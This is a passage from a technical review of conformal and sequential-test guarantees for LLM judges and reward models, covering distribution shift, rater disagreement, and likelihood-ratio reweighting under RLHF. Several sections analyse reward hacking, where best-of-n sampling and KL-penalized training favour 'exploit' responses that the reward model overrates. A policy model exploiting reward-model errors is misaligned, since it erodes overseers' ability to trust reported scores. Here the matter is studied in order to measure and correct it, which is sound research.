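A good confidence score ranks the pairs on which the judge agrees with humans above those on which it disagrees. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao et al., 2026) trains a small neural network to produce such a score from the probabilities the judge gives when prompted with different subsets of the example judgments. (Five annotators with five examples each give 155 possible subsets.) The loss penalizes the network when an agreement doesn't outscore a disagreement by a margin, which is adjusted during training. For Llama-3-70B on AlpacaEval, the chance that a random agreement outranks a random disagreement was 70% with the network, compared with about 62% with simulated annotators.

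Jin and colleagues prove a bound on how often the network misranks new pairs, but they still rely on the sequential test to bound disagreement with humans. The proof of the guarantee above does not assume that disagreement falls steadily as confidence rises, although Jin and colleagues argue that the test needs this and that a better ranking fixes cases where disagreement does not fall this way. A poor ranking makes the test stop early and accept fewer pairs, but the bound on disagreement still holds.

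Their results are therefore puzzling, because the learned score's success rate reached the guaranteed 90% in only two of eight tests. They set a target of 85% agreement, with 500 calibration pairs and δ = 10%, and tested two sequences of three judges on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena, TL;DR and HH-RLHF, a data set about helpful and harmless responses. The learned score accepted between 37% and 85% of pairs and had the highest success rate in every test, but its lowest success rate was 42.8%, on HH-RLHF.

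Measured agreement on a small test set can fall below the target even when true agreement is above it, which could explain some of the shortfall. That should happen at most about half the time, so a valid procedure would still succeed in at least roughly 45% of splits. When the judge's raw probability was used as the confidence, the success rate on HH-RLHF was 0%, although the judges accepted 59% and 72% of the pairs. The experiment must differ in some step from the procedure that Jung and colleagues proved valid.

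Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, move from pairs to choosing the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses, as in best-of-n sampling. With ten candidates, a conformal set can be informative even if it contains several responses, since a set of three excludes the other seven. The nonconformity score is the rank the judge gives to the response humans prefer most. If the calibration threshold is k, the judge's top k candidates include that response with probability at least 1 − α.

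The sequential test then decides whether to pick a single winner from the shortlist, using the judge's margin between its choice and the runner-up as the confidence score. It bounds the error rate by ε, but only for cases where the shortlist contains the human favourite. Multiplying the two guarantees gives an agreement of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% when both ε and α are 10%. This step also assumes that shortlists miss the favourite no more often on accepted cases than on average. Exchangeability does not imply this assumption, but Li and colleagues support it with experiments.

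The preferred version accepted 40% to 72% of cases in tests with ten candidates, three judges and the same four data sets that Jin and colleagues used. Agreement averaged 85% to 90%, well above the target of 81%, so the method could have accepted more cases. A one-stage test with the same margin score had success rates of only 58% to 79%. Li and colleagues attribute this to confidence no longer tracking agreement when there are many candidates.

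However, the reported figures are inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B on HH-RLHF, one-stage agreement averaged 86% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that mean and standard deviation, agreement can fall below 81% in at most about 8% of splits, even allowing for rounding, yet the reported failure rate is 20.7%. The advantage of two stages therefore needs an independent check.

| Work | Bound on disagreement in accepted cases | Target | Result on random splits | Share accepted |
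|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | holds for 90% of calibration sets | 15% | 14.2% on average; target met in 91% of splits | 63% |
| Badshah and colleagues, three benchmarks | claimed on average over calibration sets | 10% | 9.7–9.9% on average | 25–98% |
| Jin and colleagues, four data sets | holds for 90% of calibration sets | 15% | target met in 43–95% of splits | 37–85% |
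| Li and colleagues, ten candidates | holds for 90% of calibration sets under an extra assumption | 19% | 10–15% on average; target met in 94–97% of splits | 40–72% |

The shares accepted are not a ranking of the methods, since the judges, data and targets all differ.

### Calibrating on one source and testing on another

Jung and colleagues also tested splits of Chatbot Arena in which no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and the test data. At a target of 85% agreement, the judges accepted 55.4% of pairs, compared with 63.2% under random splits, and reached the target in 91.0% of these splits. At a target of 90%, they accepted 31.8% of pairs and reached the target in 90.7% of these splits.

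This is encouraging for a team that wants to judge a new chatbot, but the shift is mild. The prompts and users come from the same platform, and the chatbots were divided at random, so the test chatbots were no more likely to be hard to judge than the calibration ones. No one had trained the test chatbots to produce answers these judges prefer, either.

Badshah and colleagues tested a larger shift by calibrating on one benchmark and evaluating on another, with a target of 10% disagreement. Thresholds calibrated on RewardBench led to disagreement of 16% to 19% on MT-Bench and 15% to 20% on Chatbot Arena. Thresholds calibrated on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena led to only 3.5% to 6.7% disagreement on RewardBench, but the judges abstained more than they needed to. After calibration on Chatbot Arena, three of the four judges exceeded the target on MT-Bench, the worst with 12.2% disagreement, although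 Badshah and colleagues describe transfer between these two benchmarks as successful.

Thresholds set on RewardBench are too lenient for MT-Bench because RewardBench is easier. The 32-billion-parameter judge is wrong on 10.6% of all RewardBench pairs, so it has to abstain on only 2% to meet the target. On MT-Bench it is wrong on 21.6% of all pairs, but the same threshold still makes it abstain on only 2%. The judge's output does not reveal the problem. Correcting a threshold for new text requires either new labels or an estimate of how the text differs.

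### The order of the responses

LLM judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. The sequential test remains valid for such a judge, because wrong verdicts caused by position count as disagreements. But position is part of the input, so its distribution must be the same in calibration and in use. If the order was random in calibration and a team later always puts the new policy's response first, exchangeability fails even if the responses have not changed.

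Badshah and colleagues remove this dependence by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities for each response. A judge that gives 90% to whichever response comes first gives response A 90% in one order and 10% in the other. The average is 50%, the highest possible uncertainty, so the judge abstains. The verdict and the confidence are therefore the same in either order. The method requires two passes per pair and access to the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

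The averaged score also separated right verdicts from wrong ones better. For the 14-billion-parameter judge on MT-Bench, the chance that a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 70% to 78%. Averaging over orders does not reduce a preference for long responses, because that preference is the same in both orders.

### Disagreement among raters

The bound is on agreement with a human label, so its meaning depends on how a team chooses that label when people disagree. Jung and colleagues use the majority choice where several people labelled a pair, as in TL;DR. Chatbot Arena has only one label per pair, so the target is one user's choice.

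Suppose each rater independently prefers the more popular response with probability 75%, and the judge always picks that response. The judge agrees with a single rater on 75% of pairs, with the majority of three raters on 84%, and with the majority of five on about 90%, though it is equally good in all three cases. A target of 90% agreement is unattainable with one rater per pair and nearly attainable with five, so anyone reporting a guarantee should also report the number of raters behind each label.

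Abstention is somewhat correlated with human disagreement. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new labels for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of raters sided with the majority on pairs the judges had accepted, compared with 82% on pairs the judges had abstained on.

Random labelling errors make the threshold stricter. Badshah and colleagues flipped calibration labels at random and measured disagreement with the original test labels. If 5% of labels are flipped, a judge that disagrees with 10% of the noisy labels disagrees with about 5.6% of the original labels. The measured rates were between 4.6% and 5.6%, and judges accepted fewer pairs. With 10% flipped, even a perfect judge would disagree with 10% of the noisy labels. With 20% flipped, no judge accepted more than 0.4% of the pairs.

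Errors that human raters and the judge share make the threshold more lenient. If both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the pair counts as an agreement. The guarantee then holds for human approval but not for correctness. The guarantee also applies only to the kind of raters who labelled the calibration set.

Badshah and colleagues also drop pairs that humans called a tie, so their bound covers only pairs with a human winner. In use, nobody knows beforehand which pairs humans would call a tie, and a judge that has to name a winner will sometimes name one for those pairs. Auto-J, a benchmark that Jung and colleagues also tested, keeps ties as a third label. Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo agreed with humans on only 63.2% of Auto-J pairs. With escalation and a target of 80% agreement, the judges accepted 42.6% of pairs and reached the target in 90.2% of splits.

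## How policy optimization and new domains break the guarantee

The guarantees for ratings and pairwise judgments hold on average over responses like those in the calibration set. Policy optimization can raise the share of responses that the reward model overrates, and overrated responses are among the most likely to fall outside their intervals. A threshold fixed before optimization does not adjust to this increase.

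### Exploits under best-of-n

Suppose 5% of the reference policy's responses are exploits, meaning they have some feature that the reward model wrongly rewards, such as a confident tone. Every exploit gets the top score, but its human rating is so much lower that it always falls outside the interval. If total coverage is 90%, the interval must also miss some ordinary responses, equal to 5% of all responses. These make up 5/95, or about 5.3%, of the ordinary responses, so coverage on ordinary responses is about 94.7%.

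Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one of the n draws is an exploit. The chance of drawing none is 0.95ⁿ. If the interval misses ordinary responses equally often whatever their score, then

coverage = 0.95ⁿ × 0.947

| n | Chance of returning an exploit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 77.2% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 3.6% |

The intervals are equally wide in every row, and the average reward score rises with n. Someone who looked only at the scores and intervals would think the responses were getting better.

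Training with a KL penalty has the same effect. Suppose all ordinary responses have the same score and exploits score one point higher. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of an exploit by e^(1/β). At β = 0.5, the share of exploits rises from 5% to 28% and coverage falls to 68%. At β = 0.1, nearly every response is an exploit and coverage is about 0.1%.

Optimization can also raise coverage. If the 5% of responses that always fall outside their intervals got the lowest score instead of the highest, best-of-4 would almost never return one, and coverage would rise to 94.7%. Coverage under the reference policy is 90% in both cases, but the effect of optimization depends on whether the reward model's large errors occur at the top of its score range.

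### A bound on the lost coverage

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber and colleagues use it to bound the loss of coverage without assuming exchangeability. For ordinary, unweighted intervals, with n now the number of calibration examples, the bound is

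lost coverage ≤ (1/(n + 1)) · Σᵢ TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ))

R(Z) is the list of nonconformity scores for the calibration examples and the new example, and R(Zⁱ) is the same list after the new example is swapped with calibration example i. If the examples are exchangeable, the swap does not change the list's distribution, so every term is zero.

The bound is simpler if the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution, P, and the new example is an independent draw from another, Q:

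coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q)

To see why, fix the calibration set, and with it the threshold. Whether the interval misses is now an event that depends only on the new example, so replacing P with Q changes its probability by at most TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration sets gives the result. (*C-GRPO* proves a version that subtracts a further 1/(n + 1), which this argument does not need.)

The bound guarantees nothing once the distance reaches 1 − α, which is 0.9 for a 90% interval, because the lower bound on coverage is then zero or less. Under best-of-n, if no two responses tie, the distance between the kept response and a single draw depends only on n. It is 0.25 at n = 2, 0.47 at n = 4 and 0.78 at n = 16, so the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval falls to 65%, 43% and 12%, respectively. From n = 47 on, the distance exceeds 0.9 and the bound no longer guarantees any coverage.

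Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy further from the base policy than best-of-n sampling does. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), so using this bound to guarantee that coverage falls by no more than five percentage points requires a KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats. Best-of-4 sampling already has a divergence of about 0.64 nats.

Coverage can remain high even when the bound is vacuous. In the exploit example, coverage under best-of-4 is 77%, far above the guaranteed 43%. The bound is loose because it counts every change in the responses, including those unrelated to the reward model's errors. Barber and colleagues stress that their bound depends on the distance between nonconformity scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the responses themselves. In the example, this distance is at most 0.14 for best-of-4, which guarantees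 76% coverage.

Coverage depends only on how often the nonconformity score is at or below the threshold, so a smaller distance than total variation is enough to bound it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, and gets bounds that are generally tighter.

Computing a nonconformity score requires a human label. A team with enough labels from the optimized policy to estimate either distance between the scores could use those labels to recalibrate instead.

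Estimating the total variation distance between two policies' responses requires no labels, but it does require the probability of each response. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating total variation impractical without access to the two densities, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies the difficulty of evaluating such quantities in high dimensions as the main obstacle to using conformal methods under distribution shift. This is less of a problem for two policies on the same prompts, because the probability of any response can be computed under both. The distance is the average of max(0, 1 − π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x)) over responses from the new policy π. A few thousand samples would give a good estimate, but it would probably be too close to 1 to be useful.

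For new prompts, nobody can compute the probabilities, and the distance may be 1 from the start. A set of English prompts and a set of Korean prompts share no prompts, so the bound guarantees nothing, even if the reward model is equally accurate in both languages.

### Prompts, responses and reused labels

Exchangeability can break because the prompts change, because the policy changes, or because the policy has been trained on the calibration labels.

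New prompts break the guarantee even without optimization. A team might calibrate on chat and then deploy the same policy for medical questions. This kind of shift does not select for the reward model's errors, so coverage may rise or fall, as the disagreement rate did when thresholds were transferred between RewardBench and MT-Bench.

A new policy breaks exchangeability even if the prompts stay the same. If the prompts change too, the two effects multiply, because the probability of an example is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given the prompt. For example, if a prompt becomes twice as common and the new policy is ten times as likely to give a certain response to it, that prompt-response pair becomes twenty times as common. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses this factorization to split its measure of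 shift into a prompt part and a policy part.

Reusing the calibration labels causes feedback covariate shift, in which the test distribution depends on the data already collected. Suppose a team has ten policies whose nonconformity scores follow the same distribution. It collects nine ratings for each policy, calibrates a separate 80% interval for each, and deploys the policy with the narrowest interval. Each interval has 80% coverage on average, but the narrowest is probably narrow because its nine scores happened to be small, so its expected coverage is only 59%. With 999 ratings per policy, it would be about 78%, so large calibration sets make this kind of selection fairly harmless. But training a policy on the ratings involves far more adjustment than choosing among ten policies.

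*C-GRPO* keeps its calibration prompts out of the training data, but its conformal thresholds determine how many responses the policy generates for each training prompt. Later policies therefore depend indirectly on the calibration set, which the method then reuses to calibrate them. In the paper's experiments, coverage on held-out questions from the same benchmark was never more than 0.2 percentage points below the target, so this weak feedback seems to do little damage to coverage.

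*C-GRPO* also proposes correcting for the reuse by dividing the permitted miss rate by the number of thresholds times the number of calibrations. With five thresholds and six calibrations, a miss rate of 12% becomes 0.4%. A nontrivial threshold at that level needs at least 249 calibration examples, but the experiments had 200. The correction also assumes that each policy is independent of the calibration set, but reuse violates that assumption.

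### Reward model errors on shifted responses

The exploit example assumes that the reward model makes large errors at the top of its score range. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, provide evidence that this happens. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, kept the one that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored highest, and checked whether it was correct. With more samples, the highest score can only rise, but accuracy rose and then fell:

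| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to atypical responses. To test this, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary GSM8K responses, and used its prediction error to penalize unusual responses. With the penalty, accuracy at n = 512 rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. The penalty uses no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement at least partly supports their explanation.

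Very rare exploits could cause such a fall. If one response in a thousand is an exploit with the top score, best-of-512 returns an exploit for 40% of prompts. Yet 61% of calibration sets with 500 responses would contain no exploits.

Yu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gao and colleagues that had already described the rise and fall. The 2026 results show that it still occurs with a current sampling method and small open models. But these results measure the correctness of answers, and human ratings might fall more slowly if people also like some of the features that the reward model overrates.

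Reward models also make more errors in new domains, and the increase varies widely. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) compared reward models trained on a source domain with models trained on the target domain, all using the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2b. On Reddit answers translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese, a model trained on the English originals picked the preferred answer in 62% of pairs on average, compared with 66% for a model trained on translated preferences. On noisy posts, a model trained on cleaned-up text achieved 67%, compared with 73% for one trained on noisy text.

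The largest gap was between short arguments and long student essays. The scores from a reward model trained on the arguments correlated at 0.516 with human essay scores, compared with 0.857 for a model trained on essays. The two data sets come from different scoring exercises, so some of the gap may reflect different grading standards. That would be a change in the score given to the same response, not covariate shift.

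An early comparison suggests that unfamiliar responses reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an OpenAssistant reward model on pairs of English summaries, and it chose the one humans preferred 72.3% of the time. Translating only the prompts into French, Spanish or German reduced this to 70.3%, while translating only the responses reduced it to 65.7%. Translating the responses also made the model more overconfident, increasing the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points.

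None of these figures is a coverage rate. A drop in accuracy or correlation means errors have become more frequent or larger, but coverage falls only if more errors exceed the calibration threshold.

### Measured coverage after a shift

*C-GRPO* reports coverage on new domains for a model trained and calibrated on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer 88% of the time. They did so for 87.9% of new GSM8K questions, 83.6% of algebra questions from the MATH benchmark, 76.8% of questions from MATH-500, and 70.4% of graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. (The same paper elsewhere gives a GSM8K target of 84% for what appears to be the same model, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain.)

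The paper finds that coverage in these results is always above the total variation bound. But the distances it uses, from 0.06 for algebra to 0.29 for GPQA-Diamond, are estimates based on a few features, such as how often the model solves a question and how much vocabulary it shares with the calibration prompts. Reducing examples to a few features can only shrink the distance between their distributions, so subtracting these estimates from the target coverage does not give a valid lower bound. The measured losses still show that a change of prompts alone can reduce coverage by more than 17 percentage points.

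There appears to be no published measurement of how often conformal intervals cover human ratings of an optimized language model's responses. The closest experiment is in *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-2-small, a very small language model, to pick one of ten words. A hidden rule, based mostly on word length, ranked the words, and the rank determined the true reward. Lee and colleagues built 90% intervals for this reward from labelled responses of the initial policy. As the policy changed, they reweighted the calibration errors using an estimate of the shift. Across eight ways of turning the intervals into a training signal, average coverage on the policies' own responses was between 92.6% and 94.4%.

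Coverage can therefore hold under policy optimization in at least one setting, but that setting lacks most of what makes RLHF difficult. The policy could give only ten different answers, so it had few chances to find unusual ones that the predictor overrates. The rewards came from a fixed rule rather than from people. The coverage figures are also averages over all ten epochs of training, so they include early responses from a policy that had barely changed and might hide a decline towards the end.

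Lee and colleagues did not report coverage for unweighted intervals, so it is unclear whether the reweighting was needed. For their larger experiment, which trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and general knowledge questions, they reported accuracy but not coverage.

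## Reweighting by the known change in the policy

Developers who optimize a policy cause the shift themselves and keep both versions of the policy, so they can compute the probability of any response before and after training. *Conformal Policy Control* treats this as the main advantage of the setting. Nobody knows beforehand how people will react to a response, but the developers know exactly how its probability has changed. If the environment is stationary, this change is the only difference between the old data and the new. On this view, old human ratings remain usable after optimization, as long as ratings count for more when the response is more likely under the new policy than the old one.

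The likelihood ratio gives the right amount:

w = π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt)

The probability of the prompt appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels if the mix of prompts has not changed. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so computing the ratio takes only one pass through each policy. If the log-probability is −52.0 under the reference policy and −50.6 under the new one, the ratio is e^1.4, or about 4. A rating of that response then counts about four times as much as one of a response whose probability did not change.

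### Weighted conformal prediction

In ordinary split conformal prediction, every calibration error counts equally. Tibshirani and colleagues let each error count in proportion to its likelihood ratio and proved that the coverage guarantee still holds at every sample size. They replace exchangeability with weighted exchangeability, which holds if the joint density of the n + 1 examples has the form

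f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) · … · wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) · g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁)

where g does not depend on the order of the examples. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Independent draws from different distributions also qualify, with likelihood ratios as the weight functions. In RLHF, the calibration examples come from the reference policy and have a weight function of 1. The test example comes from the new policy, and its weight function is w.

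Imagine all n + 1 examples in a bag again, in unknown order. If the test example is example i, the joint density is w(xᵢ) · g, and g is the same for every i. The probability that example i is the test example is therefore

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁))

The factor g contains the probabilities of the human labels. These probabilities cancel only because annotators label a given response the same way before and after the policy changes.

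The test error is one of the n + 1 errors in the bag, with these probabilities, so it is at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Computing the test error requires the unknown test label, so the method places the test error's weight at infinity. This does not change whether the interval covers the label. If the test error is above the threshold, moving its weight to infinity leaves the threshold unchanged, and the interval misses the label either way. If the test error is at or below the threshold, moving its weight can only raise the threshold, and the interval covers the label either way.

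The threshold q is then the smallest value for which

(weight of calibration errors up to q) / (total calibration weight + test weight) ≥ 1 − α

If no finite value is large enough, q is infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

The nine errors from before, 0.1 to 0.8 and 3.0, gave an ordinary interval of ±0.8 at α = 0.2. Suppose the new policy is four times as likely as the reference policy to give the response with the error of 3.0, so that this error has weight 4 and the other eight have weight 1, for a total calibration weight of 12.

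If the test response has weight 1, the total weight is 13. The eight small errors account for 8/13 of it, or 62%, which is less than the required 80%. Adding the error of 3.0 brings the share to 12/13, or 92%, so the interval widens to ±3.0. If the test response has weight 4, the total weight is 16, and all nine errors account for only 75%. The interval is then infinite, so it contains every rating on the 1-to-5 scale.

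In general, the interval is finite only if

test weight ≤ α/(1 − α) × total calibration weight

which is 3 in this example. The width therefore depends on the response, even with absolute errors. Two responses with the same reward score can get different intervals because the policy has moved towards one of them and away from the other.

The weights also reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

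(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the nine errors it is 12²/24 = 6, so the single heavy example costs as much precision as losing three of the nine.

Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves each example's share unchanged, so developers can use a ratio that they know only up to a constant, provided the constant is the same for all examples. The formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy contains a factor Z(x) that differs between prompts, so weighting by exp(r/β) alone is wrong. For example, if every response to one prompt scores 5 and every response to another scores 0, optimization changes neither distribution of responses, and the correct weights are all 1. With β = 1, however, exp(r/β) would give responses to the first prompt 148 times the weight of responses to the second. Developers can avoid this error by computing the ratio from the two policies'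 probabilities.

Weighting would also repair the coverage lost to exploits. In the earlier example, where exploits score one point above other responses, optimization at β = 0.5 raised their share from 5% to 28% and cut coverage to 68%. Each exploit in the calibration set would get about 7.4 times the weight of an ordinary response, and together they would hold about 28% of the weight. If exploits have the largest errors, a 90% threshold must exceed about two thirds of those errors. Average coverage returns to 90%, but because the method doesn't identify which responses are exploits, the intervals for ordinary responses become almost as wide as those for exploits.

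The guarantee has no useful upper bound on coverage in general, because one example can hold a large share of the weight. In the example with a test weight of 1, no threshold covers a share of the weight between 62% and 92%, so the interval must cover 92% to meet the 80% target.

### The aerofoil experiment

On the aerofoil data, the shift cut the average coverage of 90% intervals from 90.2% to 82.2%. With the true weights, average coverage was 90.8%.

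Coverage also varied more from split to split than it had without the shift. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues returned to the unshifted test data and calibrated ordinary intervals on a random subset no larger than the effective sample size. The spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted intervals, so the smaller effective sample size explains the extra variation.

The weighted intervals were longer than the ordinary ones with the same effective sample size. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that they fitted the regression to unshifted data without adjusting it for the shift. A reward model trained on the reference policy's responses has the same problem. Weighting the calibration errors makes the intervals wide enough to account for the model's mistakes on the new responses, but does not reduce those mistakes.

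The experiment satisfies all the theorem's assumptions by design. The shifted test points came from the same pool of measurements, their labels did not change, and the weights were exactly the ones used to create the shift. The experiment shows that the correction works with a few hundred calibration examples and a moderate shift in two variables. It does not test whether RLHF meets the assumptions.

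### When the policy has learned from the calibration labels

In the argument with the bag, w is a fixed function. If a team trains the reward model on the calibration ratings and then optimizes a policy against it, w depends on those ratings. If the test response had been in the training data in place of example i, the team would have gotten a different reward model and a different policy. The team has to account for this difference when computing the probability that example i is the test example.

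*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) named this situation feedback covariate shift and derived the correct weights. The weight of example i is its likelihood ratio under the policy that would have resulted from training on all the other examples plus the test response. Since the test response has no label yet, the calculation has to be repeated for every label it might have. The prediction set contains each candidate label whose nonconformity score is at most the weighted threshold computed for that label. This set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however complicated the relation between the data and the policy, as long as the policy does not depend on the order of the data.

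This requires (n + 1) × (number of possible labels) training runs. With 1,000 ratings on a five-point scale, a team would have to train 5,005 reward models and optimize a policy against each one. Ridge regression and Gaussian processes need only n + 1 fits because their predictions are linear in the candidate label.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on protein design, which closely resembles policy optimization. They fitted a ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 proteins with measured brightness, then sampled a new protein from a library of 8,192 with probability proportional to

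exp(λ × predicted brightness)

This is the optimal KL-penalized policy for a uniform reference policy, with λ = 1/β. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals widened as λ grew. With 96 training proteins and λ of 4 or more, many intervals spanned the library's whole brightness range.

They also tried the ordinary weights, which treat the new distribution as if it had been fixed in advance. These weights have no guarantee here, but in the experiments they mostly made the intervals too wide rather than too narrow. The two methods agreed more closely with more training data, stronger regularization or a smaller λ, because one data point then had less influence on the new distribution.

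RLHF can avoid the problem by splitting the data. If the calibration labels play no part in training, the new policy is a fixed distribution with respect to the calibration set, and the ordinary weights are valid again. The labels must be kept out of every decision that shapes the policy, including the choice of β and when to stop training. *Conformal Policy Control* warns that using the prediction sets to select a policy also invalidates their coverage guarantee.

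Fannjiang and colleagues tested the split version on virus shell proteins, with a neural network trained on more than seven million labelled sequences and 10,000 held-out sequences for calibration. Average coverage was close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. An infinite interval gives no information about the label but always contains it, so if total coverage was 90%, the finite intervals covered at most about 88%.

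### Several rounds of training and labelling

Many teams alternate between collecting ratings and updating the policy, so the calibration set may contain responses from several policies, each trained on earlier ratings. Prinster and colleagues derived weights for this case from their general result, which covers any joint density f. The probability that example i in the bag is the test example is

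(sum of f over all orderings that put example i last) / (sum of f over all orderings)

All the terms are equal if the data are exchangeable, and only the likelihood ratios remain if the data are weighted exchangeable. For repeated rounds, the joint density f factors into the probability of each response given all earlier data and the probability of each label given its response. The product of the label probabilities is the same for every ordering, so it cancels, leaving only the response probabilities, which the developers control.

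The number of terms is still a problem. With n initial examples and t later steps that each add one example, the exact weights take on the order of

(n + 1)(n + 2) … (n + t)

calculations. For 1,000 initial examples and five steps, that is about 10¹⁵. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the last d steps in the calculation. With d = 2, the number falls to about a million, but the result is an approximation, and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

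They tested the approximation by extending the fluorescent protein task to ten rounds, with a neural network and only 32 training and 32 calibration examples at the start. Each new example went to training or calibration at random. With d = 3 or 4, average coverage stayed at or above the target in every round, while coverage fell below the target for unweighted intervals and intervals with one-step weights. The gain from d = 3 to d = 4 was negligible.

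In a separate task, a Gaussian process model selected for labelling the examples it was least certain about. The method with d = 3 kept its coverage over 70 rounds on every data set, but the baselines, including one that adjusts its intervals after each miss, did not.

Some intervals in the protein experiment were again infinite. Prinster and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the sampling distribution shifted too much for the intervals to be informative.

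For a language model, the exact weights would also require the probability of each response under policies that nobody has trained, one for each relevant ordering of the data. A team can avoid this by calibrating only on held-out ratings from a single round. The rated responses then all come from one known policy, so the simple weights apply again, but the calibration set is smaller.

### One prompt, one response, one rating

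The statistical problem closest to RLHF is the contextual bandit, in which a system observes a context, chooses one action and receives one outcome. A single step of RLHF has this form, with a prompt as the context, a response as the action and a rating as the outcome. Off-policy methods predict the outcomes of a new policy from data that an old policy collected.

Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, construct intervals for such outcomes, but they answer a slightly different question. Their interval depends only on the context, so in RLHF it would cover the rating of whatever response the new policy gives to a prompt. For this, the correct weight is the ratio of the probabilities of a rating, given the prompt, under the two policies:

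w(prompt, rating) = P_π(rating | prompt) / P_ref(rating | prompt)

Each probability is an average over all the responses the policy might give. Computing it requires a model of how people rate each response. Errors in that model can reduce coverage, by at most half the average absolute error of the weights under the old policy.

The table matches the two methods to RLHF.

| In RLHF | Weighted conformal prediction | Off-policy prediction for bandits |
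|---|---|---|
| Prompt | part of the input | context |
| Response | part of the input | action |
| Human rating | label | outcome |
| Reference policy | part of the calibration distribution | behaviour policy |
| Optimized policy | part of the test distribution | target policy |
| What the interval covers | the rating of a given response | the rating of a response not yet written |
| Weight | ratio of response probabilities | ratio of rating probabilities |

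The difference matters in medicine, where a doctor wants to know the likely outcome before choosing a treatment. A language model, however, can write its response with little computation before anyone needs an interval, so developers can use the ratio of response probabilities, which requires no model of human ratings.

Taufiq and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with four actions and 5,000 calibration examples. As the new policy moved away from the old one, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell from 90% to 87% and then 85%. Coverage stayed at 90% with the true weights and between 90% and 91% with estimated weights. The intervals with estimated weights became about 10% longer over the same shift.

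On a data set of website recommendations, ignoring the shift had the opposite effect. The coverage of ordinary intervals rose from 91% to 96%, while that of weighted intervals stayed between 89% and 91%. Half of the time, the old policy recommended the site that a neural network ranked as most relevant, and the new policies did so less often. RLHF moves the policy toward high scores instead, so the result does not show how weighting performs in that case.

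A concurrent paper with nearly the same title, *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, does not rely on the model of outcomes. For each context in the data, its method draws a new action with probability proportional to the ratio of the new policy to the old, and keeps the example only if the new action matches the recorded one. The remaining outcomes follow the new policy's distribution for each context. Weights then correct the mix of contexts, which the selection distorts. If the old policy is known, the coverage guarantee holds at every sample size. In simulations, the method kept its coverage even when the model of outcomes was wrong, but intervals that relied on that model did not.

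*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) also keeps only the calibration examples whose recorded action matches the one the learned policy would choose. Matching is practical when there are only a few treatments, but two policies that write several paragraphs will almost never produce the same text. Language models therefore require a method that weights all the calibration responses.

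Conversations with several turns are harder, because the ratio for a whole conversation is the product of the ratios for its turns. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, note that such products have high variance over long horizons. They weight individual steps instead, and their coverage bounds hold only asymptotically.

### What has to hold in RLHF

For a single response, the exact guarantee depends on three conditions: unchanged labelling, shared support and computable ratios.

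The label probabilities cancel only if annotators label a given response in the same way as they did during calibration. If a team sends annotators only the responses on which two reward models disagree, the calibration responses are no longer a random sample from the reference policy, and the weights must also include the probability that the team selected each response.

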